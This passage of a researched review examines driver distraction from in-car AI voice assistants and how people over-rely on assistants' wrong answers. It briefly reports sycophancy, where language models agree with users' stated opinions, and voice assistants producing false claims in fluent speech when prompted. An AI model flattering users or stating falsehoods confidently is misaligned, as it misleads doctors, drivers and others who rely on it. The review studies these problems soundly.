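Newer studies have not settled the question. GHSA, an association of American state road-safety offices, reports in *New Report* (2025) that drivers who use their phones are 240% more likely to crash, but this figure does not separate hands-free calls from other phone use. Police records are of limited help because they miss much of the phone use, including calls, that other data reveal, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes*.

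In 2026 the National Safety Council, an American charity, still said that research shows little or no safety advantage of hands-free over hand-held phones. This fairly describes the experiments on conversation, but it fits the road data less well if "hand-held" includes dialling and texting.

These studies do not cover conversations with AI agents. The SHRP 2 recordings ended in 2013, and their hands-free calls were between people. Dingus and colleagues included voice dialling, which is a short command rather than a conversation, among the cognitive tasks. According to the IIHS overview, the effect of voice recognition on crash risk is unknown.

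The phone results may not apply to AI assistants. If choosing easy moments to talk on the phone helps protect drivers, it may protect them less when they ask an assistant which lane to take, because they often do so just before a complicated junction.

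## What changes when the car's assistant is a large language model

By late 2026, anyone with a recent phone and a compatible car could talk to a large language model while driving. Google began adding Gemini to Android Auto, the software that shows a phone's apps on the car's screen, in November 2025 (Kim, 2025, *Gemini is here for Android Auto*). It was widely available there by May 2026. More than 250 million cars can run Android Auto (Kim, 2026, *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*), but that figure doesn't measure how many drivers talk to Gemini.

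Apple's equivalent, CarPlay, has accepted other companies' chatbots since the iOS 26.4 update. Each app needs Apple's permission, a voice control screen and a layout based on Apple's template (MacRumors, *Anthropic's Claude is Coming to CarPlay*, 2026). None of these conditions limits how long or demanding a conversation can be. Claude became the fifth major chatbot in CarPlay in September 2026 (Zac Hall, *CarPlay now works with five major chatbot apps*, 2026). Gemini followed in November (Chris Hall, *Apple CarPlay finally gets Gemini in a long-awaited update*, 2026).

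Carmakers are adding their own agents. General Motors plans to release one by software update, starting with the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq. It will control vehicle functions, plan charging stops and answer questions about faults, according to Dnistran in *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq*. GM says drivers will not have to take their eyes off the road, but this claim covers only visual distraction.

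### Fewer errors and wider topics

Drivers don't have to remember exact phrases with Gemini, so they should have fewer failed attempts than with a command-based voice system. In the Utah studies, errors made people much more frustrated but had little measurable effect on their braking. Better recognition may therefore make talking to a car more pleasant without freeing much attention for the road.

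Assistants based on large language models still make errors. The agent that Bond and colleagues built on the May 2024 version of GPT-4 did not adequately handle about 35% of requests, because of lost connections, misheard speech, delays and poor links to the car's other systems. Newer agents probably do better, but some requests are unclear even when the software hears them correctly. If a driver has two contacts called Anna, for example, an agent that guesses might give directions to the wrong one. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests how reliably in-car agents handle incomplete or ambiguous requests.

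People also talk about far more than the radio and the route. Bond and colleagues sorted 251 remarks and requests from their drivers into seven groups. The largest group was general questions, with 98, and another 27 were requests for jokes, games or stories. Another 63 concerned the drive itself, including 19 requests for advice, such as whether to honk or go around some people in the road. The agent received no view of the simulated road, so it could not determine whether there was room to go around them.

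### Gemini Live on public roads

Some tests of in-car language models involve no driving. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026), for example, describes a test in which 21 people talked to a navigation assistant in a parked car. The most informative road test so far is by Monk and colleagues, who studied a pre-release version of Gemini Live, the spoken form of Gemini, around Bowie, Maryland.

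The researchers recruited 32 drivers and excluded six for reasons including poor driving, early withdrawal and equipment failure. The paper describes a balanced group of three men and three women in each of four age bands, the oldest 55 to 60, which makes 24 people rather than the 26 left after the exclusions. Participants drove a Chevrolet Trailblazer for a little over an hour on a route with light traffic, few stops, no highways and no speed limit above 45 mph.

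Directions stayed on the car's screen throughout, with the spoken directions switched off. The drivers responded to a vibrating motor on the collarbone while doing five tasks:

- following the directions and nothing else, for five minutes
- talking on a hands-free phone to a researcher elsewhere, for about a minute and a half at a time
- asking Gemini one question and hearing one answer (single-turn), which took about 35 seconds
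- having a conversation with Gemini of at least two rounds (multi-turn), which took just over two minutes on average
- doing OSPAN, the sums-and-words task, for about five minutes

Drivers could choose what to talk about or use a suggestion. They had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini Live.

| Task | Vibrations missed | Average look at the screen | Average time between looks | Total time looking at the screen |
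|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 10.8 s | 16.5 s |
| Phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 9.8 s | 13.2 s |
| Gemini, single-turn | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |
| Gemini, multi-turn | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 7.4 s | 10.1 s |
| OSPAN | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 19.1 s | 13.3 s |

Drivers missed about 50% more signals when talking to Gemini than when only following directions. They also took about 0.1 seconds longer to respond during longer conversations with Gemini.

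Only the single question met NHTSA's 12-second limit for total time looking away, because it was short. Drivers looked at the screen for about 16% of the exchange, compared with about 8% of a longer conversation and 5.5% of the time with directions alone. The taps needed to start and sometimes end an exchange probably explain much of the difference, since they take up a larger share of a 35-second exchange than of a long one.

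Monk and colleagues found that conversations did not become more demanding as they went on. Missed signals and response times did not rise over as many as 14 turns or six minutes. However, drivers could stop when they were satisfied, so those who found the conversation tiring may have stopped before the later minutes.

A long conversation keeps the driver under load for longer, even if the load stays constant. At these miss rates, with one vibration every four seconds, a driver would miss one or two extra signals during a single question and about 13 during a six-minute conversation.

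### The case for safe deployment

Monk and colleagues conclude that their results support the safe deployment of voice-based agents like Gemini Live. They start from naturalistic driving studies, which have mostly found no increase in crashes during hands-free calls. They reason that if talking to Gemini takes about as much attention as a call, it should be about as safe. In their data, participants missed almost the same share of signals while talking to Gemini as during calls, and longer conversations of either kind led to a smaller share of missed signals than OSPAN did.

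The glance results also support their case. On average, drivers looked at the screen for well under two seconds at a time. For every task except the single question, they spent more than six seconds between looks, which earlier research suggests is long enough to rebuild a picture of the traffic. The drivers rated Gemini as easy and not very distracting.

They also argue that a driver can ask an agent aloud for a petrol station instead of typing on a screen, which is much more clearly linked to crashes than talking is. A conversation with the agent might also keep a tired driver alert, as a phone call might, and drivers on ordinary journeys can choose when to talk.

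The point about typing is the most persuasive, but it depends on what the driver would otherwise have done. An agent reduces distraction when it replaces a typed search, but if it leads the driver to discuss holiday plans for ten minutes, it adds a conversation that might never have happened. To know which effect is larger, researchers would need to record how people's habits change once they have the agent, which they cannot do in a two-hour session.

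### How similar are Gemini and a phone call?

Failing to find a difference between Gemini and a phone call does not show that they are equally demanding. The 95% interval for the single question, calculated from the paper's test results, runs from about 4 percentage points fewer missed signals than a call to 7 points more. Seven points would be half the increase from following directions to making a call. To show that the two are equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then rule out anything larger.

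The claim that Gemini is less demanding than OSPAN is also only partly supported. Drivers missed significantly fewer signals during longer Gemini conversations than during OSPAN, but the difference for the single question was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Response times did not differ significantly between OSPAN and any of the voice tasks. Monk and colleagues reasonably give response time less weight because drivers missed so many signals, but they wrongly state in their discussion that both measures distinguished the phone and longer Gemini conversations from OSPAN.

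The study had no condition in which people only drove. Its easiest task still involved reading directions from a screen on an unfamiliar route, so the results show how much load a conversation adds for someone already navigating, but not how that driver's total load compares with ordinary, undistracted driving.

The drivers were also better prepared than many owners would be. They all used a voice agent at least three times a week, and they practised each conversation task before the test, parked and on the road. Even so, some talked over Gemini at first, which made it start a new reply before finishing the old one. The study included nobody over 60, and the Utah researchers found that older drivers had more trouble with voice systems.

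The study was designed for easy traffic, and the researchers could replace a trial with a practice trial if the driver made a mistake, such as missing a turn, or met unusually difficult traffic. If talking to Gemini caused someone to miss a turn, leaving out that trial would have hidden the effect. The researchers also paused the conversation when a learner driver stopped suddenly in front of the test car. This was sensible on a public road, but it means the study provides little evidence about conversation at the moments when it is most likely to matter.

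Two of the five authors work at Google, which paid for the study, helped plan it, supplied the software and had a say in submitting it for publication. One of them, Gregory Fitch, also led the 2013 study of phone calls that the argument partly relies on. These ties are a reason for an independent team to repeat the test, preferably at higher speeds and with people who are new to these agents. They don't make the measurements wrong, and the paper reports the comparisons that weaken its own conclusions.

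The results are good evidence that practised users on quiet roads find Gemini Live roughly as demanding as a phone call. Calling it "safe" on that basis relies on crash data that don't rule out a moderate increase in risk during hands-free calls.

### Placing Gemini on the Utah scale

The Utah formula gives another way to read the miss rates. If following directions counts as 1 and OSPAN as 5, the rating for a longer conversation with Gemini is:

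4 × (0.430 − 0.287) / (0.523 − 0.287) + 1 = 3.42

By the same calculation, a phone call scores 3.44 and a single question 3.68. Ratings from the Maryland study can't be compared with ratings from the 2013 Utah study, because a phone call, the only task the two share apart from OSPAN, scored 2.53 on the DRT alone in Utah, almost a point less than in Maryland. So although the voice systems in the ten cars of 2015 averaged a similar 3.34, this doesn't show that Gemini is as distracting as they were.

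The two scales also start from different points, because the lower end of Utah's scale was driving with no secondary task. If plain driving had produced a miss rate of 20% in Maryland, a longer Gemini conversation would score 3.85 instead of 3.42. Chance could also move a rating by about a point. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that both kinds of conversation scored more than halfway from following directions to OSPAN.

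### Does steadier driving mean safer driving?

Bond and colleagues, at Virginia Tech, found an apparent benefit. Forty people, averaging 24 years old, each completed three simulator drives of about 15 minutes, one with no agent, one with an agent that played scripted remarks and one with the ChatGPT-based agent, CARA. Each drive included four incidents, such as a child stepping into the road, a car cutting in or another driver honking from behind.

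With CARA, drivers varied their speed and position less than with no agent:

- 15% less variation in speeding up and slowing down
- 22% less variation in sideways acceleration
- 16% less variation in lane position

The differences from the scripted agent were smaller for acceleration but also statistically significant. Bond and colleagues looked at 21 measures of driving, so one or two could easily differ by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for differences as strong as these three. The researchers present them as a sign that talking with an agent could make driving safer.

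Lane keeping often becomes steadier under cognitive load, so the third result could just as well be a sign of distraction. The result for speeding up and slowing down is also ambiguous, because a driver who notices the child early and brakes gently will show little variation, and so will one who notices late and barely brakes. Response times to each incident would distinguish these two cases. The researchers staged the incidents but did not measure response time, and the paper does not compare how many collisions occurred.

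The measures also cover whole drives, and drivers were silent for most of that time. The 251 remarks and requests average about six per person, not counting replies to CARA's comments on the incidents, and a few people chose not to talk to it at all. The study didn't compare the moments of conversation with the rest of the drive, so it can't show whether people drove more steadily while talking. They may simply have been more relaxed with company available.

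Drivers could also choose when to start a conversation, which the paper offers as a reason for the steadier driving. This explanation is plausible, and letting drivers choose makes the experiment more realistic than one in which a researcher tells them when to talk. If it is correct, though, the benefit depends on the driver's judgement and might not carry over to an agent that starts the conversation.

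### Agents that speak first

In Bond and colleagues' study, both agents made an unprompted sympathetic remark after each incident. A human operator played these remarks from a script because the researchers could not rely on ChatGPT to say the same thing to every driver. Drivers could reply to CARA and keep talking, but the scripted agent said nothing beyond these remarks.

Drivers disliked being talked to by an agent they could not answer. Only 2 of 39 preferred this scripted agent, and 17 of 38 ranked it last. These figures measure preference, not attention, but a driver who finds an agent irritating is likely to switch it off and lose any useful warnings it gives.

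Google's plans for 2026 include features that offer help before the driver asks. Kim describes one that notices a friend's text asking for an address, finds the address in the driver's messages, email or calendar, and offers to send it with one tap. Another uses the car's front camera to work out which lane the car is in and gives advice as the driver changes lanes or exits. The address feature could save the driver from having to search for the address and dictate a reply. The lane advice may prevent a wrong turn, but it has to come when the driver is already busy.

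Timing is therefore the main difference from a phone call. When an agent speaks first, its software has to estimate whether the driver can spare the attention. Some remarks also cannot be delayed, such as lane advice, which is useless after the junction.

A good test would give drivers the same message at easy and difficult moments and measure how quickly they respond to a hazard. It would also need to include silence as an option, since even asking "Is now a good time?" takes attention. Research on passengers in fully automated cars can help with what an agent should mention, but those passengers aren't driving, so listening can't slow their response to a hazard.

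### Agents that carry out several steps

Newer agents can look up a contact, find the address in an email, check the battery and add a charging stop from a single request. Google has also announced that drivers will be able to order food by voice on the road. For example, a driver can ask for their usual tacos, and Gemini will prepare the order and wait for them to confirm it with a tap.

A single request to the agent can replace a series of commands, which should save the driver effort. But the driver then has to wait, and may wonder whether the agent understood. Designers have to decide whether the agent should say what it is doing or stay quiet until it has finished.

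In 2026, 45 people from a car company tried two versions of the assistant in a mock-up car. One version stayed silent until it had the result, and the other gave a short spoken update about every five seconds. Requests took either 26 or 45 seconds to complete. People tried the versions both with no other task and while clicking a mouse to keep a simulated car in its lane.

Participants rated the version with updates as faster, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, although both versions took exactly the same time. They also trusted it slightly more. They rated their workload about 4 points lower out of 100 with updates, although the researchers had predicted that more speech would increase it. Most of that difference came from frustration, and ratings of mental demand did not clearly differ.

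Some participants said that several short updates were easier to take in than one long answer at the end. In the longer task, the silent version finished with 12 seconds of continuous speech. But the experiment measured opinions, not missed signals or lane keeping, and its mouse-clicking task was a poor substitute for driving. It shows that people prefer to know what the agent is doing, but not whether each update pulls their attention from the road.

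In interviews, participants wanted the agent to ask before contacting someone or sending an email, but many were happy for it to choose a fast-food restaurant by itself. That division is sensible. Asking for confirmation makes a wrong action less likely, but it also adds a turn to the conversation and takes more of the driver's attention, so a change that reduces over-reliance can increase distraction.

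### What researchers have not yet tested

The Utah researchers measured how long drivers stayed distracted after using command-based systems, but no road study has done the same for language models. Monk and colleagues told drivers to keep responding to the vibrations for the whole drive, so their recordings may partly answer this question, though the paper reports only what happened during the tasks.

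Long-term use is also untested. None of Bond and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT's voice feature while driving before, and the novelty may have affected how they behaved and how much they liked it. With months of practice, drivers might find conversations easier, as the Utah drivers did after five days. They might also talk more often and stop waiting for a quiet road. Measuring only the load of each conversation would miss these changes in when and how often they talk.

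Work done while driving is another gap. Cars with Google's software are due to get Zoom and other meeting apps, according to Kim. *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Android Auto gained Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a person's own Google data. Composing replies accounted for much of the load in the Utah message tests. An agent that drafts replies could reduce that load, or it could lead people to deal with difficult messages while driving that they would once have left until they parked.

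Emotional conversations are harder to study. Drivers in the Maryland test could choose any topic, but they had a researcher in the car and knew about the recording, so they were unlikely to bring up a divorce or a dispute with their boss. In Virginia Tech's simulator, 18 of the 251 remarks were personal, and most of those were small talk. One person told CARA that they were tired. A sympathetic agent might keep a tired driver talking when it would be better to suggest a place to stop.

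## Why people accept an assistant's wrong answers

In most of the driving studies, the conversation was unrelated to driving. But clinical and industrial assistants mostly advise on the main task, so a wrong answer can lead directly to someone giving a wrong injection or operating the wrong switch.

Advice on the main task can lower cognitive load. A grid operator who gets the right procedure immediately doesn't have to search a manual while keeping three alarms in mind. Load doesn't always fall, however. Students in White and colleagues' study responded more slowly to vibrations while Gemini was helping them read code, which suggests their load was higher. Even when an assistant does save effort, it does so partly by removing the reading and comparing that would have exposed a mistake. A study that measured only load could therefore record an improvement while people were accepting more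 errors.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias refers to errors that people make because they rely on an automated cue instead of searching and checking for themselves. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. For example, an assistant leaves out a dangerous drug interaction and the doctor doesn't look for one. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it, such as by injecting a wrong dose that the assistant recommended.

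In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, eighty students sat at a simulated flight display and used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events. It announced 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six and gave wrong instructions on six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

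The table gives the average number of correct responses per person, calculated from Skitka's totals and error counts:

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses from its help and losing about 6 through its mistakes. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being a net benefit once it got about one event in five wrong. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, though, and in a real cockpit one wrong instruction could do more harm than many missed gauge readings.

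The students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions even though they did not think it was perfect. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. The aid did not make the work feel easier or improve joystick tracking, so in this case errors rose without any measurable fall in load. In a second experiment, with 144 students, neither adding another person to watch the display nor telling people that they must verify each instruction made a measurable difference.

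### Complacency, workload and time pressure

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it depends largely on where people direct their attention. It appears mainly when people have other tasks to do by hand. They shift their attention from the automated task, which seems to be going well, to the manual tasks, which will obviously fail without it. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices.

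Skitka's experiment fits this account, because the joystick needed constant attention while the gauges already seemed to be monitored. People can also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, much as drivers on the phone failed to recognise billboards they had looked at.

Time pressure has a similar effect. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared several ways of giving people advice from an AI, and found that when people were in a hurry, advice shown at the start of a question led to more over-reliance and faster answers than the other kinds did. People with plenty of time did not show this pattern. The form of advice that saves the most time may therefore also be the one people check least.

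*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that people may also cut corners to cope with the load of using the assistant itself, regardless of how much they trust it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that checking the assistant's answers can also use up the time it was supposed to save.

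### When a check is worth the effort

One way to explain all this is to treat checking as a choice between costs and benefits. A person should check an answer when:

(chance of error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss) > effort

The loss is the harm an uncaught error would do, and it has to be measured in the same unit as the effort of checking. This invented example uses minutes of work. An uncaught error takes 600 minutes to fix, a check takes 6 minutes, and checking catches 80% of errors.

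| | Older assistant | Newer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 answers | 20 | 5 |
| Expected saving from one check | 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 = 9.6 minutes | 0.005 × 0.8 × 600 = 2.4 minutes |
| Worth 6 minutes? | Yes | No |
| Errors that get through per 1,000 answers | 4 | 5 |

The newer assistant makes a quarter as many errors as the older one, but one more error goes uncaught because its users have stopped checking. Their choice is reasonable because it saves time overall. With the older assistant, users spend 6,000 minutes on 1,000 checks and lose another 2,400 to the four errors they miss. With the newer one, they lose 3,000 minutes to the five errors and spend none on checking.

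Checking the newer assistant is worthwhile too if an uncaught error does more harm than losing 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours. A serious overdose harms the patient far more than that, but the doctor spends the six minutes checking, often while other patients are waiting. Someone who considers only their own time and trouble will check too little.

A heavy workload makes the six minutes for a check harder to spare, and a hurried check catches fewer mistakes. If pressure made those six minutes as hard to spare as 12 normally are, and halved the chance of catching an error to 40%, checking even the older assistant would no longer seem worthwhile, because the expected saving would be only 4.8 minutes.

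### Testing the model with mazes

People don't do this arithmetic at work, but the model predicts which way their behaviour should change when one of the quantities changes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested a similar model in five online studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

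- **Effort of doing the task:** without a route, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. Showing the route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes. It made no measurable difference on small or medium ones, although the researchers had expected it to help on medium ones.
- **Effort of checking:** a route written out in words ("left, up, right") was harder to check than one drawn on the maze, and people over-relied more with it. It was no better than having no route at all.
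- **Chance of catching the error:** when the drawn route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **Loss:** people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

These results are good evidence that over-reliance is not a fixed human weakness, because it fell when checking became easier or more rewarding. But the researchers kept the AI's accuracy at 80%, so they did not test whether people check less as an assistant improves. Seeing errors in one answer out of five also reminds people often to be careful. The stakes were also much lower than in medical work, where a mistake can harm a patient rather than lose someone 50 cents.

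The model can also fit almost any result unless researchers measure its terms separately. Skitka's students thought the aid was wrong nearly one time in five and could check it with a glance at a gauge. The model can explain why they followed it only if they cared little about mistakes or if looking away from the joystick task had a large downside. Both are plausible, but the experiment didn't measure either one.

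*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether an assistant's record affects how often people accept its wrong answers. People talked with an assistant that had been either helpful or unhelpful before it argued for wrong answers. Among those who got feedback on whether answers were right, the helpful assistant persuaded people 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference.

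People seem to adjust their reliance when they can find out how good the assistant is, but at work they often can't. A driver sent to a closed restaurant soon finds out, but a doctor may never learn that the antibiotic the assistant suggested was the second-best choice if the patient recovers anyway.

### Noticing that an answer is wrong

Checking an assistant's answers helps only if people can tell which ones are wrong. In an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Explanations or more detailed advice changed how often participants followed the AI, but not how well they could tell its good advice from its bad.

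Wrong answers can be more convincing than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an answer without sources or an explanation agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong answers and felt more confident about them. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot study, so this doesn't show that wrong answers are usually more convincing. However, people are especially likely to ask an assistant hard questions.

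An explanation written by a language model is much less useful for checking an answer than a route drawn on a maze. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to judge AI-generated answers using either a source document alone, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation that also recommended a verdict. The passages and the explanation both made people more efficient without lowering their overall accuracy. But people relied on the AI less with the passages and more with the explanation, and the greater reliance was associated with missing more of its errors. One reason may be that an explanation is another answer people can accept, rather than source text they can compare the answer with.

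### What conversation adds

A conversation gives an assistant more chances to persuade. In the experiment on consistently wrong assistants, people were, on average, 95% confident in their own answers before the assistant argued for an incorrect one. They accepted the incorrect answer 42% of the time after a conversation, but only 17% of the time after a fixed hint. Conversation probably also allowed more arguments than a hint did, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the back-and-forth itself.

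Fluent, confident wording can make people think an answer is less likely to be wrong without changing the actual chance of error. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators scrutinized a chatbot's content less when its language was more convincing. They missed some errors even though they knew the purpose of the experiment. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier research in which people using a chatbot for product searches tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where that answer was often wrong. In another study it cites, people called a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

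Language models also tend to agree with opinions that users express, which researchers call sycophancy. This makes their agreement weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose a doctor who is right about 90% of doses asks an assistant to confirm each one, and the assistant agrees with 90% of the right doses. If it also agrees with 10% of the wrong ones, a "yes" raises the chance that the dose is right from 90% to about 99%. If it agrees with 60% of the wrong ones, a "yes" raises the chance only to about 93%. The doctor hears "yes" either way and may feel equally reassured.

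### Hearing an answer instead of reading it

Some kinds of checking are easier when the assistant's answer is written. A doctor can compare a dose on the screen with the label on the vial. If the assistant says the dose aloud, the doctor has to remember it and may mishear "fifteen" as "fifty". Remembering the dose adds cognitive load while the doctor also needs attention to judge it.

Shi and Xue (2026), in *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, argue that voice is so easy to take in that it removes the friction that normally makes people think carefully, and can leave them feeling that they have already thought carefully. Their work concerns creating things with an AI rather than checking facts, and they find that the effect depends on the user's expertise, so a specialist might react differently from a trainee.

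Other evidence suggests that talking aloud can help people think. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Modi Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI that argued against them. Students who spoke used more words and repeated themselves more than those who typed, but they explored a wider range of ideas. However, exploring ideas is different from spotting a wrong number, and an AI that argues back gives people a reason to question it that most assistants don't.

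A human-like voice may also make people more likely to accept wrong answers. According to *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI symptom checkers, human-like systems may increase trust but also make it harder to tell automated advice from a professional's judgement. The study notes that researchers have rarely examined voice design together with people's tendency to stick to their first diagnosis. There is also little direct evidence on whether people accept more wrong answers when they hear them than when they read them.

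A voice assistant can sound polished even when what it says is false. When Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested voice assistants for NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, ChatGPT Voice produced false claims in realistic, radio-style speech 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%. Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. The testers prompted the assistants to produce falsehoods, so these figures don't measure how often the assistants mislead someone who asks an honest question.

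### Why failures are hard to anticipate

If people could predict which answers were likely to be wrong, they could check only those. With a human colleague, they can use difficulty as a guide, because someone who can work out a complicated infusion rate can usually convert grams to milligrams. This works less well with language models, which can solve very hard problems and still fail on easy ones.

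*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. They could solve at least one question in every group, so their failures were not due to lack of ability. Someone who gets a correct answer may therefore get a wrong one after slightly rewording the question, and the next person to ask may also get a wrong one.

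The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong and that would make a failure look absurd, so it overstates how often models fail on easy questions. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter less for an assistant that only listens and speaks. But even a few failures on easy questions make it risky to check only the answers to difficult ones. A doctor who looks up an unusual paediatric dose may still accept a wrong unit conversion because it seems too simple to get wrong.

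Users may not learn from experience that an assistant makes mistakes. At 5 errors per 1,000 answers, a user who checked the first 100 answers perfectly would have a 61% chance of finding no mistakes. At 20 per 1,000, the chance would be 13%. As assistants improve, more users will have checked carefully for weeks, found nothing wrong and reasonably concluded that they can stop checking.

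## How reliance on an assistant is measured

The hardest part of measuring over-reliance is finding out what a person would have decided without the assistant, especially when the advice comes in a conversation.

### Why agreement and trust are not enough

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the assistant's advice. It doesn't show whether the advice influenced those decisions. A doctor who agrees with an assistant on 90 doses out of 100 may have followed it 90 times or may have reached most of those answers alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make this objection to earlier studies. It applies even to studies that count right and wrong advice separately, because a person can make the same mistake as the assistant without having been influenced by it.

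Trust questionnaires can miss differences in how people act on an AI's advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. The two groups rated their trust in the AI almost equally, at 4.40 out of 7 with the highlighted words and 4.45 without. But when people were wrong at first and the AI was right, those who saw the highlighted words switched to its answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. This difference was only just statistically significant.

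### Answer, see advice, answer again

Most experiments now use the judge-advisor design, which psychologists developed to study advice between people:

1. The person answers a question alone, and often rates how confident they are.
2. The person sees the assistant's advice.
3. The person answers again, keeping or changing the first answer.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design or a longer version of it. The switch fraction is the share of decisions where people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Some researchers count all decisions and others count only those where the person and the assistant disagreed, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.

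For numerical answers, researchers can calculate how far the person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a doctor first sets an infusion at 40 millilitres an hour, the assistant recommends 60, and the doctor settles on 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75. It would be 0 if the doctor ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the doctor's first rate, because the denominator is zero.

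Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was right. A doctor who moves three-quarters of the way towards a dangerous rate also scores 0.75. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that use only the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
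- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a dose is safe, sees an assistant's answer to each, and answers again:

| Doctor's first answer | Assistant's answer | Cases | What the doctor does | Right in the end |
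|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 61 | Keeps the answer | 61 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | Switches in 18 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 9 | Stands firm in 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases alone, then judges them again after seeing the assistant's advice. The doctor's first answer and the assistant's advice are both right in 61 cases. Only the doctor is right in 9, and only the assistant is right in 24, so the doctor alone is right in 70 cases and the assistant in 85. The doctor switches to the assistant's correct answer in 18 of the 24 cases, which gives a relative AI reliance of 0.75, and keeps the correct first answer in 4 of the 9, which gives a relative self-reliance of 0.44. The doctor's final answer is right in 61 + 18 + 4 = 83 cases, an accuracy of 83%.

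The doctor ended up agreeing with the assistant in 90 cases but changed their mind in only 23. The rate of over-reliance also depends on how it is defined. The doctor accepted 11 of the assistant's 15 wrong answers, or 73%, but had already made the same mistake in six of those 11 cases. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these six, so by their measure the doctor over-relied in 5 of 9 cases, or 56%. Ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used the broader count and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, so two published rates of over-reliance may not measure the same thing.

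Leaving out cases where the person and the assistant make the same mistake isolates the assistant's influence, but it can hide some harm. A doctor who is unsure about a wrong dose might have looked it up if the assistant had not agreed. A study could detect this by recording the doctor's confidence before and after the advice.

The assistant raised the doctor's accuracy from 70% to 83%, but the doctor would have reached 85% by always following it. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate, in terms of performance, only when the person with the AI does better than either would alone. To meet this standard, the doctor's final answer would have to be right in 25 of the 33 disagreements instead of 22.

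### Telling good advice from bad

A colleague of this doctor could give the same first answers and see the same advice, but switch in 21 of the 24 cases where only the assistant is right and keep their answer in just 1 of the 9 where only they are right. The colleague's final accuracy would also be 83% (61 + 21 + 1), even though they accept nearly all the advice.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general leaning to accept advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to disagreements between a person and an AI. The hit rate is how often the person takes right advice, and the false alarm rate is how often they take wrong advice. The standard formulas are:

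*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

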